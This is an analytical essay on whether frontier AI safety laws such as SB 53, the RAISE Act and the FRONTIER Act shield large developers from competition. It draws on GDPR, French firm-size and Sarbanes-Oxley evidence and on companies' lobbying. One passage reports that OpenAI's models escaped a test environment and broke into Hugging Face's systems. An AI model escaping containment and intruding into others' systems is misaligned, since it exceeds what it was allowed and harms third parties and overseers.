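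Within a week of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation taking effect, websites had cut their use of outside vendors by 15%, and the vendor market had become 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase, because websites were more likely to keep them than smaller vendors. A website that shares its visitors' data takes on legal risk, so it has reason to prefer a vendor it trusts to comply with the law. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that websites' choices, rather than visitors' choices, drove the change.

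By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. A rise that disappears within seven months is not a regulatory moat, but websites may have returned to small vendors because nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, so even after returning to its old level it could have been lower than it would have been without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to measure that growth, and they trust their one-week estimates most. They observed which vendors the sites used but not what the sites paid.

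The effect on phone apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

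Most of the apps that left had few users, so their loss mattered little to consumers. The loss of apps that were never launched mattered more. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. That is close to the 47% fall in entry, which is what we would expect if success were close to unpredictable. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, a higher cost would have deterred only the ones that nobody wanted, and the number of hits would barely have changed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

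The study cannot fully isolate the GDPR's effect because almost every app can have European users, which left no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. Entry also fell in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely explanation, but anything else that affected both stores at the time would look like an effect of the law. The decline began before May 2018, which could mean that developers anticipated the law or that entry was falling for unrelated reasons.

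Venture investment fits the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors made about 80 deals a month with European ventures in 2014 and about 50 after the GDPR took effect, while their deals at home rose from about 200 to 350. These counts alone do not separate the law's effect from that of other changes in those years.

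### Firms that stay below a threshold

An exemption spares small firms these costs but can discourage them from growing. Chilson warned of this when he criticised SB 53's revenue threshold. The best-known evidence comes from France, where a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and meet many other requirements. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above.

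They estimated the cost of the duties from this pattern. In their model, a firm chooses the number of workers that brings the highest profit:

profit with up to 49 workers = output − wage × workers

profit with 50 or more = output − (1 + t) × wage × workers − F

Here t is a cost that rises with every worker and F is a fixed cost. A firm that would have had 52 workers may earn more by stopping at 49, while one that would have had 200 pays the extra cost and hires slightly fewer people. The implied cost is higher when more firms stop at 49 and there are fewer at every size above that. Garicano and colleagues put t at about 2.3% and found that it mattered much more than F. They estimated a loss of 3.4% of national output because French wages cannot easily fall to offset the cost.

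A later study casts doubt on whether the firms were really small. The data on firm size came from tax returns, in which employers state their own headcount. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and colleagues recalculated headcount from payroll records, which are harder to manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that reported too few workers jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. The presence of works councils varied with the reported headcount. About 25% of firms that declared fewer than 50 employees had one, compared with 60% of those that declared more.

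Many firms thus appear to have kept growing while under-reporting their size to avoid the duties. Garicano and colleagues considered evasion and thought it did not change their results, but their estimate depends on the shape of the distribution of reported firm sizes. If much of that shape comes from false reporting, the threshold harmed growth less than they calculated. Workers also got less protection than the law promised. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compares firms on either side of the threshold and suggests that it may have had only limited effects on their performance or growth.

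Most of the American evidence comes from Sarbanes-Oxley. Regulators repeatedly postponed its internal-control duties for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared companies below the threshold with somewhat larger ones between mid-2003 and the end of 2005. The smaller companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news in the quarter when their float was measured each year, which lowered their share prices and therefore the measured float. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers wanted to save their shareholders money or to avoid scrutiny of themselves.

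*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) covered a longer period, 1994 to 2018, and found companies bunching below three thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. Companies did not bunch below a threshold in years when it was not in force, which is good evidence that the rules caused the bunching. But it found that companies mainly replaced shares with debt and left their operations alone, whereas Gao and colleagues found cuts in investment. The difference matters for competition because a company that borrows to buy back its shares can still build a better product.

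The two studies also don't settle how much the rules cost. Ewens and colleagues estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value in total. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds only modest bunching at $75 million from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015, and questions whether the burden was large. However, it notes that bunching does not measure compliance costs directly. If complying costs $1 million, a company near the threshold will stay below it if doing so costs $100,000, but will comply if staying below costs $2 million. To account for this, Ewens and colleagues use outside estimates of what it costs a company to carry too much debt, so their 4.1% depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

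### Gains for small firms

Garicano and colleagues give the clearest estimate of a gain for exempt firms. In their model, the duties make large firms hire fewer people, which lowers wages. Small firms pay the lower wages without bearing the duties. If wages can fall freely, profits rise by about 7% at small firms and drop by more than 1% at large ones. These figures are calculated from the model, not observed, and they depend on the disputed data. A rule can therefore help challengers while hurting workers and reducing total output, which falls in the model because too many people end up working for less productive firms.

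A rule can also create business for new firms. The number of websites using privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled after the GDPR, while other vendors lost customers. Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would form a similar but small market.

There is less support for the idea that regulation helps entrants by making buyers or investors trust them. If the Sarbanes-Oxley audit had won small companies enough trust to pay for itself, they would have had no reason to stay below $75 million. But avoiding the audit can hurt shareholders even when it suits managers. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, calculated that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that misreporting of their internal controls cost $719 million.

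European patents give some reason to doubt that regulation generally stifles new technology. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, examined 4.7 million patent applications and found no absolute decline in EU patenting after the GDPR, the European Green Deal or the AI Act. Compared with similar countries, the EU did worse on total privacy technology patents but better on high-quality ones. Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2% of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States to stricter regulation.

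This is consistent with the finding on apps, since most apps involve no patent and an established company can file as many patents as ten newcomers. The data do not test the EU's compute threshold because they were released in February 2026, six months before enforcement began. Subsidies also make the rules' effect harder to isolate, because the EU paired both the Green Deal and the AI Act with large public investments, which may have raised patenting while the rules held it back.

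### What carries over to AI developers

Fixed costs weigh more on small firms in AI as well, but the size of the effect found for apps does not carry over. Google's store had about 2.1 million apps in mid-2016, and Janßen and colleagues' figures imply revenue of about $43 billion that year, or roughly $20,000 per app. Most apps must have earned far less, since a few popular ones took much of the total. At that scale, a $5,000 legal bill is enough to end a project. For a developer that spends $100 million on a training run, the equivalent compliance bill as a share of that spending would be $25 million, and estimates for current AI laws are far lower.

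Unlike the GDPR, the American clauses also spare small developers, and New York leaves out universities to the extent that they do academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU's compute threshold is closer to the GDPR, but reaching it would still cost far more than an ordinary app developer could afford.

The peak among mid-sized firms has a closer parallel in AI, where a developer that has just become "large" under SB 53 loses its exemption before it has a compliance department, like the American firm with 500 employees. But headcount is a poor guide to where the peak would fall among AI developers, because an AI company with 200 staff can spend more than a manufacturer with 20,000. The disadvantage is also modest in Trebbi and Zhang's data. The mid-sized firm spends 2% of its payroll on compliance, only 0.3 percentage points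 more than the largest firms.

The evidence on apps is more worrying if success is as hard to predict in AI as it was in the Play Store. In the earlier invented example, a $560,000 bill stopped about one in every hundred profitable projects. That project would be the least promising of the hundred if investors could predict success, but as likely as any other to become a market leader if they could not. Frontier AI is probably somewhere in between, because a developer can roughly forecast a model's capability from the compute it plans to use, but not whether a new training method will work or whether customers will switch.

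Buyers' preference for large vendors carries over to AI only if buyers bear some of the risk. Under the GDPR, a website could be liable for sharing data with a careless vendor. SB 53 and RAISE place their duties on the developer, so a bank that buys access to a start-up's model does not break either law if the start-up fails to publish a report. That could change if customers began to insist on the government's voluntary review or the leading laboratories' planned standard.

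AI developers are unlikely to slow their growth to stay below a threshold. The French duties cost more with each worker a firm hired, but most duties in AI laws do not. For a developer with a payroll of $100 million, a 2.3% charge on labour and a flat bill of $2.3 million cost the same. If the payroll doubles, the labour charge rises to $4.6 million and the flat bill does not change, so only the labour charge gives the developer a reason to hire fewer people. A flat bill discourages growth only just below the threshold, and a fast-growing developer would soon pass through that range. Its investors also expect growth and would probably not accept a halt to save $2 million.

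Developers are more likely to avoid the threshold on paper. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer with revenue close to $500 million could delay some sales from December to January and gain a year of lighter duties. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window makes this harder. *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2017) reports that French firms also split themselves into several legal entities to stay below 50 employees. SB 53 prevents this, but the FRONTIER Act might not, because its definition of an affiliate is faulty.

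Developers can also avoid a compute threshold by shifting computation from training to inference, which is the computation a model does when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it compared attaches any duty to inference. A developer could train a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations and let it compute for longer on each answer to compensate. The extra computation adds to the cost of every answer, so this approach suits a company with few customers better than one with millions. Like false headcounts in France, this workaround would limit the harm to competition but also weaken the law.

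The results on stock-market listings may be the most useful guide to American AI laws. Ewens and colleagues studied 21,066 venture-backed start-ups and calculated that repealing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised their average yearly chance of going public from 0.95% to only 0.96%. Many of them were already small enough to be exempt. Removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised it to 1.4%, and those costs explain 7.4% of the decline in listings since 2000. Likewise, if a covered-model clause sets its threshold above almost every start-up, repealing the law would save most of them nothing.

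The remaining costs affected companies' decisions to go public much more than listed companies' decisions to leave the stock market, probably because a listed company has already paid the set-up costs and cannot recover them. An AI developer that already has a safety framework and an incident-reporting system is in a similar position. If a covered-model clause does reduce competition, the most likely sign is therefore that investors decline to fund a training run, which is much harder to observe than a company closing.

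## What developers' lobbying shows

If a covered-model clause protects large developers from competition, large developers should want one. Researchers can check this from the companies' letters, draft bills and donations, without waiting years for data on new entrants. The record is mixed. Most of the largest companies fought SB 1047, several of them later accepted milder state laws, and by September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for binding national rules.

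### Who wanted which law

| Law or bill | For | Against | Wanted changes or backed only part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, with reservations, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic at first |
| SB 53 | Anthropic; Meta called the signed law a positive step | Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, once amended | Andreessen Horowitz, through a group it backs; trade groups with Google and Meta as members | Anthropic at first |
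| FRONTIER Act | No AI developer among the endorsements its sponsor published | | OpenAI backed the audits; Anthropic circulated its own draft |

SB 1047 imposed the heaviest duties of the state measures, and developers' positions on it were nearly the reverse of what the critics' theory predicts. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI argued that the bill would hamper innovation by regulating how developers build models rather than the harm people do with them. OpenAI added that national security risks were a federal matter. Anthropic, a younger company that the bill would also have covered, asked for amendments, got some of them and then gave measured support. Musk, whose company xAI was barely a year old, wrote on X that California should probably pass the bill.

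Opposition from the investor Andreessen Horowitz fits better with the theory that covered-model clauses protect large developers from competition. In a letter to Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while start-ups would have to pay expensive outside counsel to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The legislature later removed the criminal penalties for perjury.

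The firm had weak evidence that the bill would reach start-ups. It claimed that even early-stage AI companies routinely had training costs above $100 million, but it cited the total sums that start-ups had raised, while the bill's test was the cost of compute for a single model. To show that well-funded start-ups have little money left for lawyers, the firm cited an article about OpenAI's losses.

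Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as the voice of small companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, its founders called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). But the firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Techdirt points out that Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. The firm's opposition to SB 1047 therefore doesn't show whether it expected the bill to hurt small developers, large ones or both.

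OpenAI has changed its position most often. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. The company opposed SB 1047 a year later. By July 2026 its head of global affairs was praising California, New York and Illinois for moving the country towards a common baseline (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53.

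### What support and opposition can prove

A company's position on a bill is weak evidence because several motives lead to the same position. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a clause is a moat. Suppose also that a large developer would support a moat 60% of the time, and would support a clause that isn't one 40% of the time, out of worry about safety or its reputation. If the developer does support the clause, then

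chance that it is a moat = (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%

If the developer opposes the clause, the chance falls to about 22%. The percentages are invented, but a developer's support or opposition will not change the estimate much unless developers are much more likely to support a clause that is a moat than one that isn't. Counting the positions of several companies helps less than it seems to, because the companies share trade groups and copy each other's arguments.

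A company that opposes a bill expects to lose from it or hopes for something better, such as a milder federal law instead of a state one. Its opposition doesn't show that its rivals would have lost less. A leading developer gains from a costly rule only if prices rise by more than its own costs, so a bill could hurt small developers badly and still be unattractive to Google. Meta had a further reason to oppose SB 1047, because it published its models' weights and the bill's duties were hardest on developers who did so.

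A developer's support for a law is just as ambiguous. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, two years before SB 53 required one, so complying required relatively little new work. The company may have backed the law because it believed in it, because a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, or because the law would make less careful competitors do the same work. Holding competitors to the same requirements would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, but mainly over other large developers, since SB 53 gives smaller ones lighter duties.

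### What the companies asked for

A company's motives are easier to infer from the provisions it requests than from whether it supports or opposes a bill. A company that wanted protection from competition would ask for wide coverage and for duties that newcomers find hard to meet, while one that wanted a milder law would ask for lighter duties for itself, even if its rivals also benefited.

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor recommending that the state avoid duplicating other frameworks. In the letter, which PYMNTS quotes, OpenAI proposed treating a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the proposal would have removed most of its added compliance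 costs. A newcomer could also sign the code, but one that did not sell in Europe would be taking on European duties to avoid Californian ones. A federal agreement would depend on the agency having time for a small company. OpenAI was mainly asking for a milder law, though established developers could have used the proposed exemption more easily than newcomers.

OpenAI went further in its requests of September 2026, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates before release. Lehane, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wanted the rules to be "capability-based". Of all the companies' requests, this combination looks most likely to protect large developers from competition. Capability-based rules can cover a rival that has matched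 the leaders at low cost, and a wait before release hurts a company with one product and little cash the most. The effect would depend on how long the evaluation took and whether Congress exempted small developers.

OpenAI gave a different reason for now backing some California bills it had not endorsed before. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), the company cited a recent jump in capabilities. In July, its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After such an incident, a company could want stricter rules out of concern or to repair its reputation, even if it had no small rivals.

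The request also came after months of work on federal policy. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On 15 September, the company endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, which was its first support for a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

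Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, points the other way. As Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes it, the draft differed from the FRONTIER Act in three ways that would have made life easier for covered developers:

- Evaluators could certify themselves and would not need a federal licence.
- The Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no deference to the department's judgment.
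- The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Self-certified evaluators would compete on price and leniency, which would be bad for safety but would do little to protect large developers from competition. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic worried more about the government's power over Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to revise the bill after the criticism. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough".

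The large developers do not agree with one another. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all afford this, so if the requirement mainly kept out smaller rivals, all three would have reason to favour it.

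### Bootleggers and Baptists

A law can have both sincere supporters and supporters who expect to profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American states and towns banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

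The details of a rule can show whether a commercial group has shaped it. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act led to a requirement that all new coal-fired power plants use scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner coal from the West. A simple limit on emissions could have satisfied the environmental groups, but it would have let plants comply by switching to western coal.

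SB 53 fits this pattern poorly. Safety groups and Anthropic supported it, but its main concession on scope gives developers with less revenue lighter duties. A company seeking protection from those developers would want the opposite, and a safety advocate has no obvious reason to want the concession unless it helps the law pass.

The FRONTIER Act has many public-interest supporters. Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* collects praise from research institutes, advocacy groups and policy experts, but none from a company that builds frontier models. The clearest commercial beneficiaries would be firms that sell audits, since the bill would require developers to buy them. TechNet, a network of technology executives, was more guarded. In its statement on the bill, it called the sponsors' broader June draft "a constructive starting point".

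Yandle's idea applies to opponents of regulation too. Start-up founders and academics who sincerely want open research make a respectable public case that also serves investors and large companies that want lower costs. In New York, the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, hired a firm to provide "hyperlocal activation services", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The plan included recruiting local people to speak up and organising online petitions. Many of those people may have believed what they said, but their numbers partly reflect how much the group could spend.

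### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

The best-known accusation of capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of what AI systems might become.

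Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He wrote that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million.

The point about customers is true but does not refute the charge, because a start-up that builds a legal assistant on Anthropic's model is a customer, not a competitor in selling frontier models. Anthropic could want thousands of such customers and still want fewer rivals. The point about the exemption is stronger. Anthropic's sales were then running at about $7 billion a year, so it took on the full duties, while a new rival with little revenue had only the basic ones. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because the basic duties still apply to small frontier developers.

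Sacks could reply that a state law with a generous exemption makes it easier to pass a stricter one later, or that the burden falls on a rival that has just passed $500 million. Neither reply shows that Anthropic was seeking that result. Clark had criticised an early version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, partly because he thought its large fines for minor violations could endanger smaller companies. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, rejected the criticism and said he had written the bill so that it would not apply to those companies. Clark's complaint is hard to reconcile with a plan to use state laws against small rivals, unless he made it for show.

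### Money for and against the RAISE Act

Opponents of the RAISE Act funded one campaign against the bill and another against the man who wrote it. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against RAISE and other New York bills. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto RAISE.

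Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, said he had shown early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some of them responded with detailed suggestions. He said Californian venture capital groups declined and then became some of the biggest spenders against the bill. Early access gave the companies the bill would cover a chance to shape it, which was not available to any future challenger that did not yet exist or did not yet expect to be covered.

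Bores then ran for Congress and became the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Andreessen Horowitz helped launch the $100 million fund, according to *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), and its large donors included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. By February 2026 it had spent about $1.1 million on advertisements attacking Bores. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and an affiliated fund spent about $450,000 supporting Bores.

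These sums are far too large to be explained by the cost of compliance. At the earlier estimate of $560,000 a year, Anthropic's donation would pay for about 36 years of compliance with RAISE, and $100 million would pay for nearly 180. The donors probably care more about the laws that might follow, including federal ones, and about which politicians will write them. The spending shows that AI companies and investors expect future rules to matter a great deal, but it doesn't show whether those rules would protect anyone from competition.

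The money came from more than one side of the industry. Brockman helped to fund attacks on the sponsor of a law that OpenAI publicly supported when Hochul signed it. Spending on ordinary lobbying is even larger and is harder to assign to a single bill. Issue One, a campaign-finance reform group, counted $50 million in federal lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

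### Capture that weakens the rules

Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways companies influence or evade regulation, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, sponsoring research and ignoring existing laws. They looked for these in 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

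They found 249 instances, and 49 of the articles also contained an argument used to justify the companies' conduct. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and arguments about competitiveness in 12. None of the eleven recurring arguments was a call for stricter rules.

This is some evidence that big AI companies more often try to loosen rules than to turn strict ones against rivals, but the method made that result likely. Birhane and colleagues based their list partly on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies, which often fought regulation. The list includes dominant firms that dictate standards to everyone else, but not firms that support a law because it would burden smaller competitors. The articles also predate the fights over SB 53 and RAISE, and what journalists reported may differ from what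 companies did most.

The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers labelled each of the 100 articles separately. At first they chose exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say their results cannot show whether any of this conduct changed a law.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint about weak rules in the FRONTIER Act's June draft. Haworth told Gizmodo that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". In Haworth's view, it gave OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic more power because it demanded less of them than state laws did.

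Weaker rules usually lower costs for every covered developer, as when SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their requirements for outside evaluation. Protection from lawsuits may be an exception. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm, but later withdrew its support. If a law gave such protection only to developers of covered models, a smaller firm outside the definition would be at a disadvantage because it could still face ordinary lawsuits.

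### Lobbying and antitrust law

By September 2026, critics on the left and right were accusing AI companies of seeking favourable rules, but they wanted different remedies. In June, Nick Gillespie of the libertarian magazine Reason recalled Mark Zuckerberg's comments from 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. Zuckerberg conceded that a larger company like his had the resources to follow more rules, and that a smaller one just starting might find it harder. He was describing a fixed compliance cost, but six years later his company opposed SB 1047.

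On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejected President Trump's view that no regulation was needed but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argued in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies were asking for their own regulator, freedom from state laws and immunity from laws against collusion. She thinks a new regulator is easier to control than old laws, so she would rely more on lawsuits by injured people and enforcement by state attorneys general, and would add new safety laws.

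Her approach would make capture harder, because no single office could give the industry what it wanted. But it might not be easier for entrants. Ordinary liability has no $500 million exemption, and a verdict that Google could pay from a week's profit might close a start-up.

The immunity Amodei had requested from the US government was a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI, on 18 September, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

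American law treats lobbying and agreements differently. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railway companies that had campaigned for laws to hold back the trucking business. The Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law does not forbid people to seek legislation, even if their aim is to hurt competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it extended the principle to lobbying officials. A small mine had claimed that large coal companies and a union pressed the Secretary of Labor for a higher minimum wage at companies that supplied a government-owned utility, because small mines would struggle to pay it.

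The coal case closely resembles what critics suspect in AI. If Google and OpenAI openly lobbied for a compute threshold because it would ruin a cheaper rival, the rival would generally have no antitrust claim. The main exception is for shams, in which a company uses the government's process itself to harm a rival, for example by filing baseless objections to the rival's application only to delay it. Because of this immunity, the companies' motives cannot be inferred from the absence of successful antitrust suits over AI lobbying.

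An agreement among competitors is not exempt from antitrust law merely because its purpose is safety. If four developers privately agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade. However, the subscribers would have to show that an agreement existed, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), showing that companies behaved alike is not enough. Several executives who publicly called for a slowdown could each have reached that view independently. If they were asking the government to impose one, the lobbying immunity would probably protect them too.

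Asking for a waiver is also lobbying, so Amodei could do it freely. Acting as if the government had already granted one would be riskier. A waiver limited to sharing test results and security warnings would pose little threat to entrants, particularly if they could join the talks. A waiver that allowed the leaders to agree on release dates or common release conditions would let them restrict competition without persuading a legislature. In November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

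Writing industry standards falls between lobbying the government and making agreements with competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a private safety code that many states adopted as law. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic pipe lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust immunity for lobbying did not cover this conduct, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. The leading AI laboratories could therefore ask Congress to adopt a standard that hurts their rivals, but they could be liable if they rigged the private process that produced it.
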